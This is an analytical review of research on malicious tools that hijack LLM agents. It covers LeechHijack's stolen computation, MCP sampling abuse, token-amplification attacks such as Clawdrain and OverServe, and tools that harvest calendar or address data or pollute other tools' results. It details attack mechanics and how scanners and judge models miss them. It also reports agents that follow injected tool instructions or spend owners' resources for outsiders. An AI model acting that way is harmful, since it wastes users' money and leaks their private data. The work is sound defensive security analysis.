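| Model | Normal run (tokens) | Run with LeechHijack (tokens) | One stolen question (tokens) | Stolen question as share of normal run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 113,906 | 123,627 | 8,888 | 7.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50,280 | 45,335 | 5,149 | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45,420 | 56,308 | 5,919 | 13.0% |
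| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78,106 | 71,965 | 5,994 | 7.7% |

With Qwen and Gemini, the hijacked runs used fewer tokens in total than the normal ones. Answering the attacker's questions still used tokens, but the interruption sent the agent down a different path that happened to be shorter on average. A user who compared monthly bills might therefore see no increase.

Most of the 8,888 tokens went to processing earlier text, not to producing the answer. An agent's model processes the conversation so far again at each step, including its instructions and the results of earlier calls, so a short question in the middle of a task also uses tokens for everything before it. If the attacker put the same multiple-choice question to a model directly, it might use a few hundred tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, a million stolen answers would cost the victims $8,888, while the attacker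 could have bought them for a few hundred dollars.

Zhang and colleagues call the attack economically motivated and "monetizable", but judging by these figures, it would probably be a poor business unless it reached a very large number of agents. The attacker would also have to build a tool that people want and run its server. Someone who already had a popular tool might still find the attack worthwhile, because the victims bear the waste.

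The paper reports an average token overhead of 18.62% across all models and deployments. The abstract describes this as the increase over a normal run, while the main text describes it as the tokens used by the stolen work relative to a normal run. The two measures can differ a lot for a single model, as the table shows, but a simple mean over the 14 combinations of model, agent and benchmark is about 18% for both.

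However, some of the underlying averages seem inconsistent. For OWL on GAIA, the paper gives an overall average of 22,174 tokens per stolen question, but the highest average for any of the four tool categories is 16,726. The overall average could not be higher than every category average if both covered the same tasks, so either it includes tasks outside the four categories or there is a mistake. The DeepSeek figures in the example above do not have this problem.

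Hijacked runs took 3.33% longer on average, or about three seconds, which is tiny compared with the ordinary variation between tasks. In one group of DeepSeek runs without the attack, the average time was 118.9 seconds, with a standard deviation of 121.8 seconds. Several groups of hijacked runs finished faster than the normal ones, so it is hard to tell from these results whether the attack slows an agent down.

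### Whether the user's task suffers

Zhang and colleagues conclude that LeechHijack leaves the agent's capabilities unchanged, but they report changes in accuracy on the user's tasks, and their text and results table conflict on the direction. They write that Gemini had the largest drop, at 8%, while Qwen and GPT-4o improved by 6% and 5.5%. In the table, Gemini did better under attack in six of seven comparisons, GPT-4o did worse in five and Qwen did worse in four. The text may have the signs reversed.

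The clearest damage was to DeepSeek running in Pydantic-AI, where accuracy fell in six of seven comparisons and by 12 percentage points on average. On GPQA questions that used browser tools, it fell from 62.5% to 37.5%. With OWL, accuracy hardly changed. The reported percentages for DeepSeek in the local deployment fit small groups of roughly 24 to 54 tasks, so one extra failure could move a score by two to four points. Even so, users of some agents might well notice that something was wrong, because their tasks would fail more often.

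### What the 77.25% measures

The average success rate of 77.25% reported in the abstract is the mean of six results, all with DeepSeek. The abstract gives this figure just after stating that the researchers tested four model families and three deployment types, so a reader would assume it covers much more.

| DeepSeek deployment | During GAIA tasks | During GPQA tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Local (OpenManus) | 67.91% | 75.23% |
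| Hybrid (Pydantic-AI) | 86.84% | 77.14% |
| Cloud-hosted (OpenManus) | 79.56% | 76.83% |

On GAIA tasks, the other models scored 65.00% (Qwen), 75.61% (GPT-4o) and 43.62% (Gemini). The mean for all four models in the local deployment is about 63%, a better estimate of the result across model families. OWL appears in the cost tables but not in this comparison.

These percentages measure how accurately the agent answered the attacker's questions, not how often the hijack worked. If the agent tried to answer a question and got it wrong, the attacker received a useless answer, but the user still paid for it. Gemini's 43.62% could mean that the agent often ignored the questions, or that it usually tried to answer them and did badly. The published scores do not show which happened, although the difference matters to the victim.

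Even a perfect hijack would be limited by the model's normal accuracy. DeepSeek's developers report 87.10% on MMLU when the model gets the questions directly, so its hijacked score of 77.25% is close to nine-tenths of its normal performance. Gemini's hijacked score was about half of its reported 83.40%. These comparisons are rough because the developers ran their own tests under different conditions.

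The results also do not show that an attacker could steal more demanding work. Zhang and colleagues did not test tasks as complex as those in GAIA, and they expect the attack would succeed less often on them. They suggest that an attacker could improve accuracy by giving several victims the same question and combining their answers. Each useful answer would then require several hijacked calls, which would make an already wasteful attack less efficient.

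### Testing "practically undetectable"

Zhang and colleagues describe LeechHijack as "practically undetectable" by existing code auditing or runtime monitoring. They tried two scanners that examine tools before use. MCP-watch reported the same 13 problems in the clean and malicious versions of the tool. MCP-scan raised only one warning, which concerned the wording of a calculator's description and was unrelated to the attack. These results are reasonable evidence that those two scanners missed the attack.

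The evidence on monitoring is weaker. The researchers ran each user task five times and compared the normal variation in token use with the number of tokens one stolen question added. That number fell within the normal range for every category of tool, and the range for browser tasks was wide enough to fit eight stolen questions in a row. An alarm based on a run's total token count would therefore probably miss the attack. But the total is a crude measure, and anyone who reads the run's log can see an unrelated chemistry question in the middle of a weather query.

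The paper's final experiment confirms this. After each run, the researchers had a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, read the full log and judge whether the run was clean. They prompted it either directly, asking whether the log contained evidence of a backdoor attack through tool calls, or indirectly, asking whether the agent had strayed from the user's request and wasted resources.

| Prompt | Logs | Hijacked runs caught | Clean runs cleared | F1 |
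|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Qwen, OpenManus | 96.08% | 95.10% | 0.96 |
| Direct | Qwen, OWL | 38.61% | 91.18% | 0.52 |
| Direct | Gemini, OpenManus | 68.63% | 100.00% | 0.81 |
| Direct | Gemini, OWL | 39.60% | 94.12% | 0.54 |
| Direct | Average | 60.73% | 95.10% | 0.71 |
| Indirect | Average | 99.78% | 19.12% | 0.71 |

F1 is a score with a maximum of 1 that rises when a judge catches more attacks and falls when it raises more false alarms. In the best case, the judge caught 96.08% of the hijacked runs, so the attack is detectable in some settings. The judge did much worse on OWL, a system in which several agents work together, probably because OWL's longer, more complicated logs made the attacker's question harder to pick out.

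The two prompts have the same average F1, but they fail in opposite ways. With the indirect prompt, the judge flagged almost every log. If about half the logs in the test came from hijacked runs, as the scores imply, a judge that flagged every log would have an F1 of 0.67, only slightly below the indirect prompt's 0.71.

Real use would contain far fewer hijacked runs. Nobody knows the true proportion, but suppose it is one in 1,000. With the direct prompt's average rates, 1,000 runs would produce:

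1 hijacked run × 60.73% ≈ 0.6 correct alarms

999 clean runs × 4.90% ≈ 49 false alarms

Someone investigating the alarms would check about 80 innocent runs for each real theft. The indirect prompt would raise about 808 false alarms to catch the one hijacked run. The perfect score for clearing Gemini's clean runs on OpenManus offers limited reassurance because it seems to rest on roughly 100 clean logs, and a judge with a 3% false alarm rate could clear that many by luck.

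Having a model read every log would also use more tokens than it saved. If one run in 1,000 loses 8,888 tokens, the average loss is about nine tokens per run, and reading a log takes more than that. A company might still want to audit its logs to catch leaked data or deleted files, but stolen computation alone would not justify the expense.

The judge could be more useful for deciding whether to trust a tool than for catching individual thefts. If a company reviewed 20 runs that used the same tool, and the tool had hijacked every one, the direct prompt would flag about 12 on average, compared with about one for a harmless tool. The gap would shrink if the attacker activated the tool only occasionally. The comparison would also be less reliable if the judge's mistakes were not independent, since a judge that misclassifies one log from a complicated agent may misclassify them all.

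### Is it just prompt injection?

LeechHijack is a form of prompt injection, although Zhang and colleagues classify prompt injection as explicit toxicity. Prompt injection is better understood as a method, since an injected instruction can lead an agent to break a rule or, as here, to do something the rules allow.

The researchers acknowledge building on earlier work in which text from tools changed what an agent did next, so their claim to have found a new class of attack is too strong if it refers to the method. The new part is mainly how they use it, including the way the second call carries the answer out and brings back the stored result.

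Unlike most prompt injection, this attack gives the agent a task that is harmless in itself. A filter or a well-trained model may refuse an injected instruction to send passwords to a stranger because the instruction is suspicious. But people often want models to answer chemistry questions, and the only thing wrong with this one is that the user did not ask it.

Treating the attack as prompt injection also suggests using existing defences against it. One approach is to train or configure a model to keep trusted instructions separate from data and not to obey the data. Zhang and colleagues describe such a defence but did not test it against LeechHijack, which leaves a considerable gap in their argument that current defences fail.

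Such a defence would have to allow for honest tools, which also return questions. If the user asks about the weather in Springfield, a good weather tool might return a question about which state they mean, and the agent should call it again with the answer. This exchange has the same form as a LeechHijack attack. An agent that refused to answer any question from a tool would be less useful, so the agent has to decide whether each question serves the user's task. The chemistry question obviously doesn't, but an attacker could choose work much closer to the user's subject.

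### Related attacks on newer models

The most relevant later study, *Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examines attackers who get an agent to spend its owner's resources without obtaining those resources themselves. For example, an agent might refuse to reveal the key to a paid online service but agree to use the service for the attacker.

The researchers wrote 900 prompts covering 300 scenarios and ran them in simulated environments that recorded what the agent did. The scenarios involved resources such as computing power, usage budgets, private documents and official accounts. For each scenario, they compared a request to use the resource with a request to hand it over.

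| Model | Agent hands over the resource | Agent uses the resource for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.4% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.6% | 89.6% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 7.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.4% | 82.8% |

The agents complied in 79.3% to 93.9% of cases involving quotas and budgets, the category closest to LeechHijack. Zeng and colleagues also ran two demonstrations outside the simulations, on agents they had deployed themselves. In one, an agent on the platform Moltbook used its paid model access to run an evaluation for an outsider. In the other, an agent in a Lark group chat trained a model for an outsider on its owner's GPUs.

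In this study, the attacker was a person who sent the agent a request, and no malicious tool was involved, so it doesn't replicate LeechHijack. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the agent completed 90.4% of legitimate tasks and 84.1% of the attacker's. It hardly distinguished between them, but it may not have been able to, because the unmodified agents seem to have had no verified information about who was asking. In LeechHijack, the agent at least knows what the user asked for and could compare the attacker's question with it.

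The defence that Zeng and colleagues propose would not apply directly to LeechHijack either. It checks the sender's identity and the initial request before the agent starts work, which reduced the attacker's success rate from 84.1% to 23.6%. In a LeechHijack attack, the initial request is a genuine question about the weather from an authorised user, and the attacker's question arrives after the check.

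In a newer study, *A2M*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used manipulated tool results to steer agents running on GLM-4.6. Their attacks aimed to extract data, tamper with the agent's environment and disrupt its reasoning, and succeeded 74.4% of the time on average. They did not try to steal answers. They also refined the attacks on the same model they tested, so the success rate might be lower on an unfamiliar model.

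On a shared supercomputer, an attacker could steal much more than a few thousand tokens. The poisoned log file in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* could also lead the agent to launch an unrelated computing job that the user's account is allowed to submit. One such job could occupy expensive hardware for hours, making the theft far more profitable than collecting multiple-choice answers.

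These results make it likely that an agent running on a newer model would still answer a harmless question from a tool at least some of the time. They don't show how often it would do so or whether its answers would be useful.

### MCP sampling

A server can use an agent's model without tricking the agent, because MCP has a feature called sampling that lets servers openly request model output. In the version of the Model Context Protocol specification that preceded the July 2026 revision, the server sends the client a prompt and a maximum reply length. The client runs the prompt through the user's model and sends back the output. A server that summarises files, for example, can offer good summaries without its developer paying for a model.

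An attacker could get the same chemistry answer through sampling as through LeechHijack, but sampling would show the client which server was making the request and what it was for. The client could then show the user the prompt, limit the number of requests and record the tokens each server used. The theft would also use fewer of the victim's tokens, because a sampling request does not include the agent's conversation by default.

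These controls are optional, however. Under the original 2024 Model Context Protocol specification, a human "should" always be able to deny a sampling request. The later version also recommended approval controls and rate limits, again with "should", so a client could omit them and still conform to the standard.

Researchers at Unit 42 built a server that summarised code and connected it to a widely used coding assistant, which they did not name. When the user asked for a summary, the server sent the code to the user's model through sampling, with a hidden request for a fictional story added at the end. The model wrote both, and the server received them, but the assistant condensed the output before displaying it, so the user saw only the summary.

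According to Unit 42, the story added the equivalent of about 1,000 words, which the user paid for. An attacker could use the same method to request something useful instead of a story. The extra text appeared in the server's console output, where few users would look. In two further demonstrations, the server planted an instruction that changed the assistant's later replies and made it write a file without the user's knowledge.

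Unit 42 tested only one assistant and gives no success rates. It also notes that the first attack depended on how this assistant condensed its output, and that another assistant might display the full text or warn the user. The study therefore shows that the theft is possible, but not how many products allow it. Like LeechHijack, the theft is implicit toxicity if the host lets the server use sampling, because the server then has permission to request output and the rules don't specify what the output must be for.

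The protocol's maintainers have since deprecated sampling, according to the announcement of the July 2026 revision by Model Context Protocol (2026). It still works, but new software should not adopt it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the maintainers could remove it, at the earliest, in the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027.

In Model Context Protocol's *2577 deprecate roots sampling and logging*, the proposal behind the change, the maintainers say they are retiring sampling mainly because few clients had adopted it and it was complicated to implement properly. They also call it the most security-sensitive of the three features being retired, and count the reduced risk as a benefit. If a server needs a model, they advise its developer to connect directly to a model provider. The developer would then normally pay for the computation, which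 removes the legitimate reason for a server to use the user's model.

Until then, the new revision changes how servers send sampling requests. Previously, a server could send one to the client at any point during a call. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the server now returns a result marked "input required" that contains its request. The client obtains the answer and repeats the original call with the answer attached, and the server can then return the real result.

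This is almost the same sequence as LeechHijack's, with a question in place of the first result and the answer in the second call. But here the question is marked "input required", so a client can recognise it and apply any limits or approval rules it has. LeechHijack's question arrives as an ordinary result and goes straight to the model. Removing sampling will close the route that Unit 42 used but will not affect LeechHijack, because tools will still be able to return any text.

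## Tools that multiply the cost of a task and still complete it

A malicious tool can make an agent use far more tokens, calls or computing time than its task needs, at the user's expense. This is called resource amplification. Unlike the work LeechHijack makes an agent do for a stranger, the extra work is useful to nobody, so the attack mainly suits someone who wants to drain a victim's budget or overload the victim's computers. As with LeechHijack, this is usually implicit toxicity, because access rules rarely cover how much an agent writes in response to a tool.

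### How a tool prolongs a task

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, altered the text of benign MCP servers so that they returned a result only after a series of long, pointless calls. Altered this way, the weather tool would require two extra inputs, a step number and a long list that serves only to make the model write more. When the agent called the tool with "New York" and the first list, the server would reply that the request was in progress and request another call with the next step number and another full list. If the model abbreviated a list, the server would reject it and request the same step again. After the last step, the server would return 72°F and partly cloudy, which the unaltered tool would have returned on the first call.

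Operators usually cap the number of tokens a model can write in one turn. Earlier attacks of this kind mostly tried to make a model write one enormous reply, so the cap also limited the damage. A series of tool calls gets around it, because each call is a new turn with its own allowance. If the cap is M tokens:

output in one turn ≤ M

output in n turns ≤ n × M

Zhou and colleagues set M at 16,384 and used six tool calls, which could produce up to 6 × 16,384 = 98,304 tokens. One model, Seed-32B, averaged 90,298 tokens per query on one benchmark, close to that maximum.

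### Results in a simulator

In this study, the attacker runs the MCP server, and whoever pays for the agent's model bears the cost. Zhou and colleagues tested six models in a simulator built from Qwen-Agent, an open-source agent framework, rather than in a deployed product. They used 261 queries from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL, two benchmarks for tool use. Each query needed only one tool, and the tools returned fixed placeholder values instead of live data.

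The attack multiplied the average output by between 65.51 and 658.10. These four results include both extremes:

| Model and benchmark | Normal output (tokens) | Output under attack (tokens) | Multiple | Normal task success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B, BFCL | 157 | 68,464 | 436 | 95.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | 98.1% | 96.2% |
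| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 65.5 | 90.4% | 84.3% |

Mistral Large had the largest multiple on BFCL because it normally writes only 87 tokens, even though it wrote fewer tokens under attack there than any other model did on either benchmark. Seed-32B had the smallest multiple but wrote about 28,000 more tokens under attack than Mistral Large.

An attack counts as successful only if the agent makes the long series of calls and still completes the user's task. Zhou and colleagues describe the success rate as close to the normal one. That is true of Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench, but the gap reaches 19 percentage points for Llama-DeepSeek-70B on BFCL. When an attack fails, the agent may have ignored the extra demands and answered correctly, or it may have given the user a wrong answer, and the combined score does not separate these cases.

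The attack also raised energy use, from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours with Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench. Across the models, the part of GPU memory that holds the text being processed went from typically under 1% full to between 35% and 74% full at its peak. This can slow down other people's work on the same server, even if they never installed the tool. When an unrelated, harmless workload ran alongside the attack, its speed fell by about half on average, and by 64.6% with Seed-32B on ToolBench.

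Zhou and colleagues tried several ways of detecting the attack. A filter for unnatural text scored the server's messages as no more unnatural than ordinary tool documentation. A prompt asking the model to stop if its own behaviour looked suspicious almost never worked. Two safety models, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, even with access to the full exchange. These models check for unsafe content, and a long list of numbers is not unsafe. A program that compared each tool's token use with its past use would almost certainly detect a jump from 260 to 81,830, and Zhou and colleagues recommend developing defences of this kind. Hard limits on tokens or calls capped the cost, but the attack tended to use up whatever the limits allowed.

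### What the user pays

Suppose the model costs $10 per million output tokens. For Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench, the cost of one query is then:

Normal: 260 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0026

Under attack: 81,830 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $0.82

A person who asks about the weather once a day would pay about $25 more over a month, which they might not notice. A company whose agents make 10,000 such queries a day would pay about $8,183 a day instead of $26, or roughly $3 million a year instead of less than $10,000.

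That assumes every query goes through the malicious tool. If only one in 100 does, the company's daily bill roughly quadruples, from $26 to about $108, but the increase is small enough for a large company to mistake for growth in use.

### Clawdrain: the same idea on a working agent

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Feng and Wang (2026) tested a similar attack on OpenClaw, the self-hosted assistant that the ClawHavoc skills also targeted. The attacker publishes a skill, and the owner of the agent's model account pays. The researchers installed the skill only in their own copy of OpenClaw, which they connected to commercial models with real billing.

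The skill fetched BBC headlines. It told the agent that the data provider first required several rounds of verification, each with a long list of numbers. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro called this system "fascinatingly complex" and went ahead.

However, OpenClaw agents can run programs, and the models used this to write short scripts that produced the lists. The most demanding version of the skill required five lists of 2,000 numbers, but Gemini wrote only 1,273 tokens in total. As with LeechHijack, most of the extra token use came from reprocessing the conversation at each step. Gemini's total input rose 16.4-fold, from 13,337 tokens to 218,697.

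| Model | Normal request | Most demanding version | Cost multiple | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.0193 | $0.2861 | 14.8 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.0078 | $0.0227 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.1869 | $1.0112 | 5.4 | No |

These costs are upper bounds because they apply the full price to cached text, which providers store after processing it once and often bill at a discount. About nine-tenths of Gemini's input came from the cache. In Claude's failed run, the conversation grew longer than the model could take in at once, so the agent had to condense it. The owner paid about a dollar and did not get the headlines. With the two milder versions, Claude returned the expected result for $0.80 and $0.74.

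The multiples are far below the simulator's 658, partly because a normal request to a working agent is already expensive. OpenClaw gives the model thousands of tokens of instructions and history before any attack begins. The gap in dollars is much smaller, since the milder versions added about $0.56 to $0.61 to a Claude request, compared with about $0.82 for Llama-3.3-70B in the calculation above.

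Whether the owner notices the repeated calls depends on how they use the agent. A chat window may show every call, while a terminal that displays only short progress messages may hide them. If the agent runs on a schedule, the owner may see nothing until they check the logs or the bill.

Dong and colleagues note that a skill can also raise costs without prolonging any task. OpenClaw sends the instructions of every enabled skill to the model on every call, even if the agent never uses that skill. They did not measure this cost. If a skill's instructions contain 5,000 unnecessary tokens and the agent makes 1,000 model calls a day, the model processes an extra five million tokens a day.

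### Old replies that stay on the bill

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind LeechHijack, focuses on the repeated input in Clawdrain. The attacker runs or has taken over a remote tool that an agent already uses. The tool returns a long, plausible reply, which the agent keeps in its history because later steps may need it. The owner of the model account then pays for that reply again on every later call.

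Suppose the agent starts with P tokens of instructions and questions, each tool reply adds T tokens, and the agent makes N model calls. If nothing else adds to the history, the total input is:

N × P + (N(N − 1) ÷ 2) × T

With P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, ten calls process 65,000 input tokens and twenty calls process 230,000. Doubling the number of calls multiplies the input by about 3.5. In a very long session the factor would be nearly four, because the second term grows with the square of N.

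The same effect makes the earlier estimate of $0.82 too low. Zhou and colleagues count only output and treat the growth of input as secondary. The 81,830 tokens over six calls average about 13,600 per call. If the agent kept all six lists in its history, it would process about 286,000 extra input tokens by the time it answered. At an assumed $2 per million input tokens, that would add $0.57, although caching could reduce that amount considerably.

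Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions with six families of models, including honest sessions for comparison. They used real model services, but the agent was their own test program and they controlled the accounts and tools, so they did not test a deployed product.

The headline figure is that a session's total input reached 14,293 times the input of its first model call. This ratio does not compare the attacked session with a normal one. The attacked sessions started with a request of only 2 to 10 tokens, which helps make the first call small, and honest sessions also grow as they go on. The record came from Mistral Large, whose honest sessions had a median ratio of 23.7. The highest attack ratio was therefore about 600 times the honest median, and the median ratio for the same attack on that model was about 180 times the honest median. On Llama-3.3-70B, the attack's median ratio was slightly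 lower than that of honest sessions because the agent soon stopped calling the tool.

The 69 attacked sessions for which Zhang and colleagues could calculate a price cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most. The nine priced honest sessions cost $0.014 on average and $0.025 at most. Nine is a small sample, but the two groups overlap little, and 51 of the attacked sessions cost more than $0.10.

The researchers also compared attacked and normal sessions that each had four turns and four tool calls. In these sessions, the basic version of the attack raised the cost by only 25% on one provider and 31% on the other. Bulky replies therefore add only modestly to the cost of a short session. To do serious damage, the tool has to keep the agent going for many more turns.

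### OverServe: a status tool that tells the truth

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can multiply the cost of a task without returning false or bloated results. The attacker is a customer of a company that sells business software with a built-in agent. Customers pay a subscription and can submit tools for the company to review and add, while the company pays for the agent's model.

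The customer submits a tool that reports whether a background process, such as the synchronisation of a staff directory, has finished. The customer then asks the agent to do an ordinary job, such as creating a discussion channel and posting a message, and to make sure the synchronisation is complete. If other people keep changing the directory, the synchronisation never finishes. The tool accurately reports that updates are pending, so the agent keeps checking long after it has created the channel.

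In one test with the model Qwen3.8-27B, the number of tool calls rose from 5 to 200 in all three repetitions, and the channel and message passed the researchers' checks each time. The agent stopped only because it reached the 200-iteration limit the researchers had chosen, so the 40-fold increase partly reflects that limit.

Yu and colleagues then varied the conditions on a similar task, with a limit of 40 model turns:

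| Condition | Median tool calls | Calls to the status tool | Agent stopped by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronisation already complete | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| Ten updates arrive, then no more | 37 | 33 | Yes |
| Updates keep arriving | 40 | 36 | No |
| Tool always reports that updates are pending | 40 | 36 | No |
| Tool considers only updates made before its first check | 22 | 18 | Yes |

The agent never called the status tool when it received only the original task. Without the tool, the request to confirm synchronisation led to a median of seven calls. The attack therefore depends on combining the tool with the request, and a reviewer who examines either one alone may reasonably approve it.

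Across five benchmarks of business tasks and four models, the average increase was 10.3-fold (a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme ratios). The largest increase on any benchmark was 93.88-fold, in requests sent to software services by an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5. These averages are likely to overstate what a typical attempt would achieve, because the researchers selected the tasks and some of the results use the highest count recorded under attack. In a smaller comparison, the median increase in total token use was 8.7-fold, but only an estimated 1.62-fold if the provider did not have to reprocess repeated text.

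The business services were also simulated. In the test with continuing updates, an update arrived every three seconds and took the system four seconds to process, so the backlog could only grow. The attacker does not control the update rate in the paper's threat model. A real directory that permanently fell behind would be faulty even without an attacker, and its operator would have good reason to fix it. An attacker would more plausibly look for a process that is merely busy during working hours.

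OverServe is an awkward case of implicit toxicity. The tool stays within its permissions, does what its description says and would be useful to an honest customer. A malicious customer causes the harm by combining it with a request that will keep the agent busy. Another difference is that the victim is the company that runs the agent, whereas in most of the other cases it is the user.

### Telling malice from bad design

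These attacks are all meant to let the user's task finish, so checking the final answer usually won't reveal them. Token use is a better clue, but benign software can also waste many tokens. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (2026) compares two designs for an agent that runs machine learning experiments. On one task, the agent used 627,000 tokens when it kept its state between steps and 1.25 million when it did not. That design choice roughly doubled token use, while the attack in the four-turn comparison raised the bill by 25% to 31%.

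Many legitimate tasks also need a lot of tool calls. *Persistent Billable State* tested a limit on consecutive tool calls on 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps each, and the limit interrupted all of them. Neither a large bill nor a long series of calls is enough to show that a tool is malicious.

Asking what each extra call achieves is more helpful. A search tool that returns results one page at a time may cause ten calls, but each page contains something new. The lists in *Beyond Max Tokens* contribute nothing to the answer, which the server could have returned after the first call. If a local tool's code requires a long input but only checks its length and format, the publisher should explain why the tool needs it. An investigator cannot read the code of a remote weather tool but may be able to query the same weather service directly. If the service answers in one request, there is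 no obvious reason for the tool to need six.

The cause may still be innocent, such as a developer misunderstanding the service's requirements or leaving in a verification step that the service no longer needs. An old mistake is less likely if the tool's history shows that it returned the same forecasts in one call last month and began to require long lists after an update, although the update could have introduced a new mistake.

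A slow tool requires a different test. In the OverServe experiments, a tool that truthfully reported pending updates and one that always reported them produced the same median number of calls, so the agent's log may not distinguish them. Someone has to compare the reports with the service's own records. If the reports are false, the tool is broken or malicious. If they are true, the next step is to examine the request, especially whether the same customer repeatedly asks for confirmations their work does not need.

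Even then, the tool's design may be the easiest thing to change. When the status tool considered only updates made before its first check, the median fell from 40 calls to 22 and the agent stopped by itself. An honest developer would probably accept this design, since most people who ask whether a directory has synchronised want to know about changes already made, not those colleagues might make while the agent waits.

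## Tools that reach data and actions through the agent's other tools

A remote weather tool receives only what the agent sends it, but the same agent may have other tools that can read the user's email, calendar or documents. The agent's model reads the results from all of these tools and writes the input for every call, so the weather tool can receive private data that its own permissions do not let it fetch.

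### How data moves between tools

Suppose a user asks whether they will need an umbrella for tomorrow's appointment. The agent has the remote `get_weather` tool and a calendar tool that the user has connected to their account. The weather tool now has an input field for the event the user is planning for, as well as one for the location. According to the tool's description, knowing the event helps it choose the right hours of the forecast.

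| Call | The agent sends | The tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar tool | Tomorrow's date | "10:30, oncology follow-up", with the address of a New York hospital |
| Weather tool | "New York" and "oncology follow-up, 10:30" | Rain until noon |

The user gets a correct answer, and the weather tool's publisher learns that someone in New York has a cancer appointment. No access rule prevented this, because the calendar tool could read the calendar, the agent could call the weather tool, and nothing limited what the agent could send to it.

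The forecast needed only the time, and a careful model might have sent only that. If the publisher added the field to collect such details, this is implicit toxicity, but the field alone does not prove that intent, because an honest but careless developer might have created the same one.

Li, Cui and colleagues, in *Les Dissonances*, describe each step of an agent's work with two functions:

chosen tools = select(S, D)

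result = exec(chosen tools, S)

An agent's model works from its current context and the descriptions of its tools, and each tool's result is added to the context before the next step. In the agent frameworks studied, which are software libraries for building agents, one tool generally cannot read another's results directly. But the publisher of a malicious tool writes that tool's description, receives whatever the model copies from the context into the tool's input, and adds text to the context with every reply.

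### How a malicious tool joins a task

*Les Dissonances*, which appeared at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, examines how a malicious tool can get an agent to call it along with a benign one.

A malicious tool can get called before a legitimate one if it is described as preparing the legitimate tool's input. For example, the Yahoo Finance News tool needs a company's stock ticker, such as AAPL for Apple, to find news about the company. The researchers made a tool described as converting company names into tickers, and agents called it just before the news tool. GPT-4o-mini could supply the tickers and use the news tool correctly without the converter, but it still called the converter when it was available.

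Malicious tools can also exploit the input formats of other tools. A YouTube search tool takes a search term and a number separated by a comma, so the researchers made a tool advertised as a way to write this input. They also made tools advertised as checkers for web addresses or JSON, a common format for structured data. Many tools use these formats, so an agent could call the same malicious checker when using any of them.

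An attacker can get a malicious tool to run after a legitimate one by presenting it as a way to check or complete the legitimate tool's result. The researchers, for example, presented one of their tools as a way to add tax and tips to a taxi fare.

A malicious tool can also take a legitimate tool's place. In one test, the model Qwen2.5 selected a search tool described as fast over a standard Google search tool for all 30 queries. The method was less reliable with GPT-4o-mini, which selected tools with rewritten descriptions for every query against some competitors and for none against others.

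A reviewer would have trouble rejecting such tools on sight, since honest developers also publish converters and checkers. Some popular honest tools have emphatic instructions about when an agent must call them. LangChain, one of the two frameworks in the study, lets a set of tools load its descriptions from a server when the agent starts, so the reviewer may read a harmless description while the agent receives a different one.

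### What it can take or change

Once the agent calls the malicious tool, the tool's publisher can harvest data from the task. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a travel agent that had a tool for finding the nearest airport. The user asked for the airport nearest to Cali, in Colombia. The malicious tool supposedly checked the location by comparing it with the user's own. If the agent knew the user's home address from earlier in the conversation, it sent the tool that address along with "Cali". The request for the address could be in the tool's description, an input field's description or the field's name.

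People do confuse cities that share a name, so the check has a plausible purpose. In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Liao and Cui (2025) note that a malicious tool may handle only data relevant to its stated function. A rule that blocks irrelevant data would not stop such a tool.

The publisher can also pollute another tool's results. A malicious tool that runs first can change the legitimate tool's input. In one test, it replaced Netflix's ticker with Nike's, so the legitimate tool looked up the wrong company. A malicious tool that runs afterwards can change the output, as when a tool presented as a financial data checker raised a stock price by 10%. Either change could lead an agent that trades shares to place a bad order. In the Netflix case, the legitimate tool's records would show that it returned accurate data for the ticker it received.

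### How many real tools proved vulnerable

The researchers built a program called Chord to test this on real tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, another popular framework. For each target tool, Chord used GPT-4o to design one malicious tool to run before it and another to run after. Chord then gave an agent five tasks with each malicious tool. If the agent called the malicious tool, Chord tested whether that tool could harvest the target's data or pollute its results.

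Of the 281 tools they collected, the researchers tested 66. They left out those that required paid accounts or a complicated setup.

| Framework | Tools tested | Agent called the malicious tool | Harvesting worked | Polluting worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 37 | 27 (73%) | 27 (73%) | 22 (59%) |
| Llama-Index | 29 | 23 (79%) | 21 (72%) | 23 (79%) |
| Both | 66 | 50 (75%) | 48 (72%) | 45 (68%) |

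The percentages in the last row are rounded down, as in the paper. Its introduction gives the 72% and 68% as shares of the 50 tools in the first result, but based on the counts, they are shares of all 66. Among the 50, harvesting worked against 96% and polluting against 90%, so almost every tool that an attacker could attach to was also vulnerable to harvesting or polluting.

A target counted as vulnerable if a single attempt worked in either position, which is a low bar. If each of ten independent attempts had only a 10% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be:

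1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Chord could also rewrite a malicious tool that did badly and try again. However, the success rates for individual attempts suggest that the low bar does not explain most of the result. For the vulnerable LangChain tools, agents called the malicious tool at a median rate of 100% when it was meant to run first and 60% when it was meant to run second. Polluting was less reliable. It succeeded in at least two of five attempts for half of the tools vulnerable to it.

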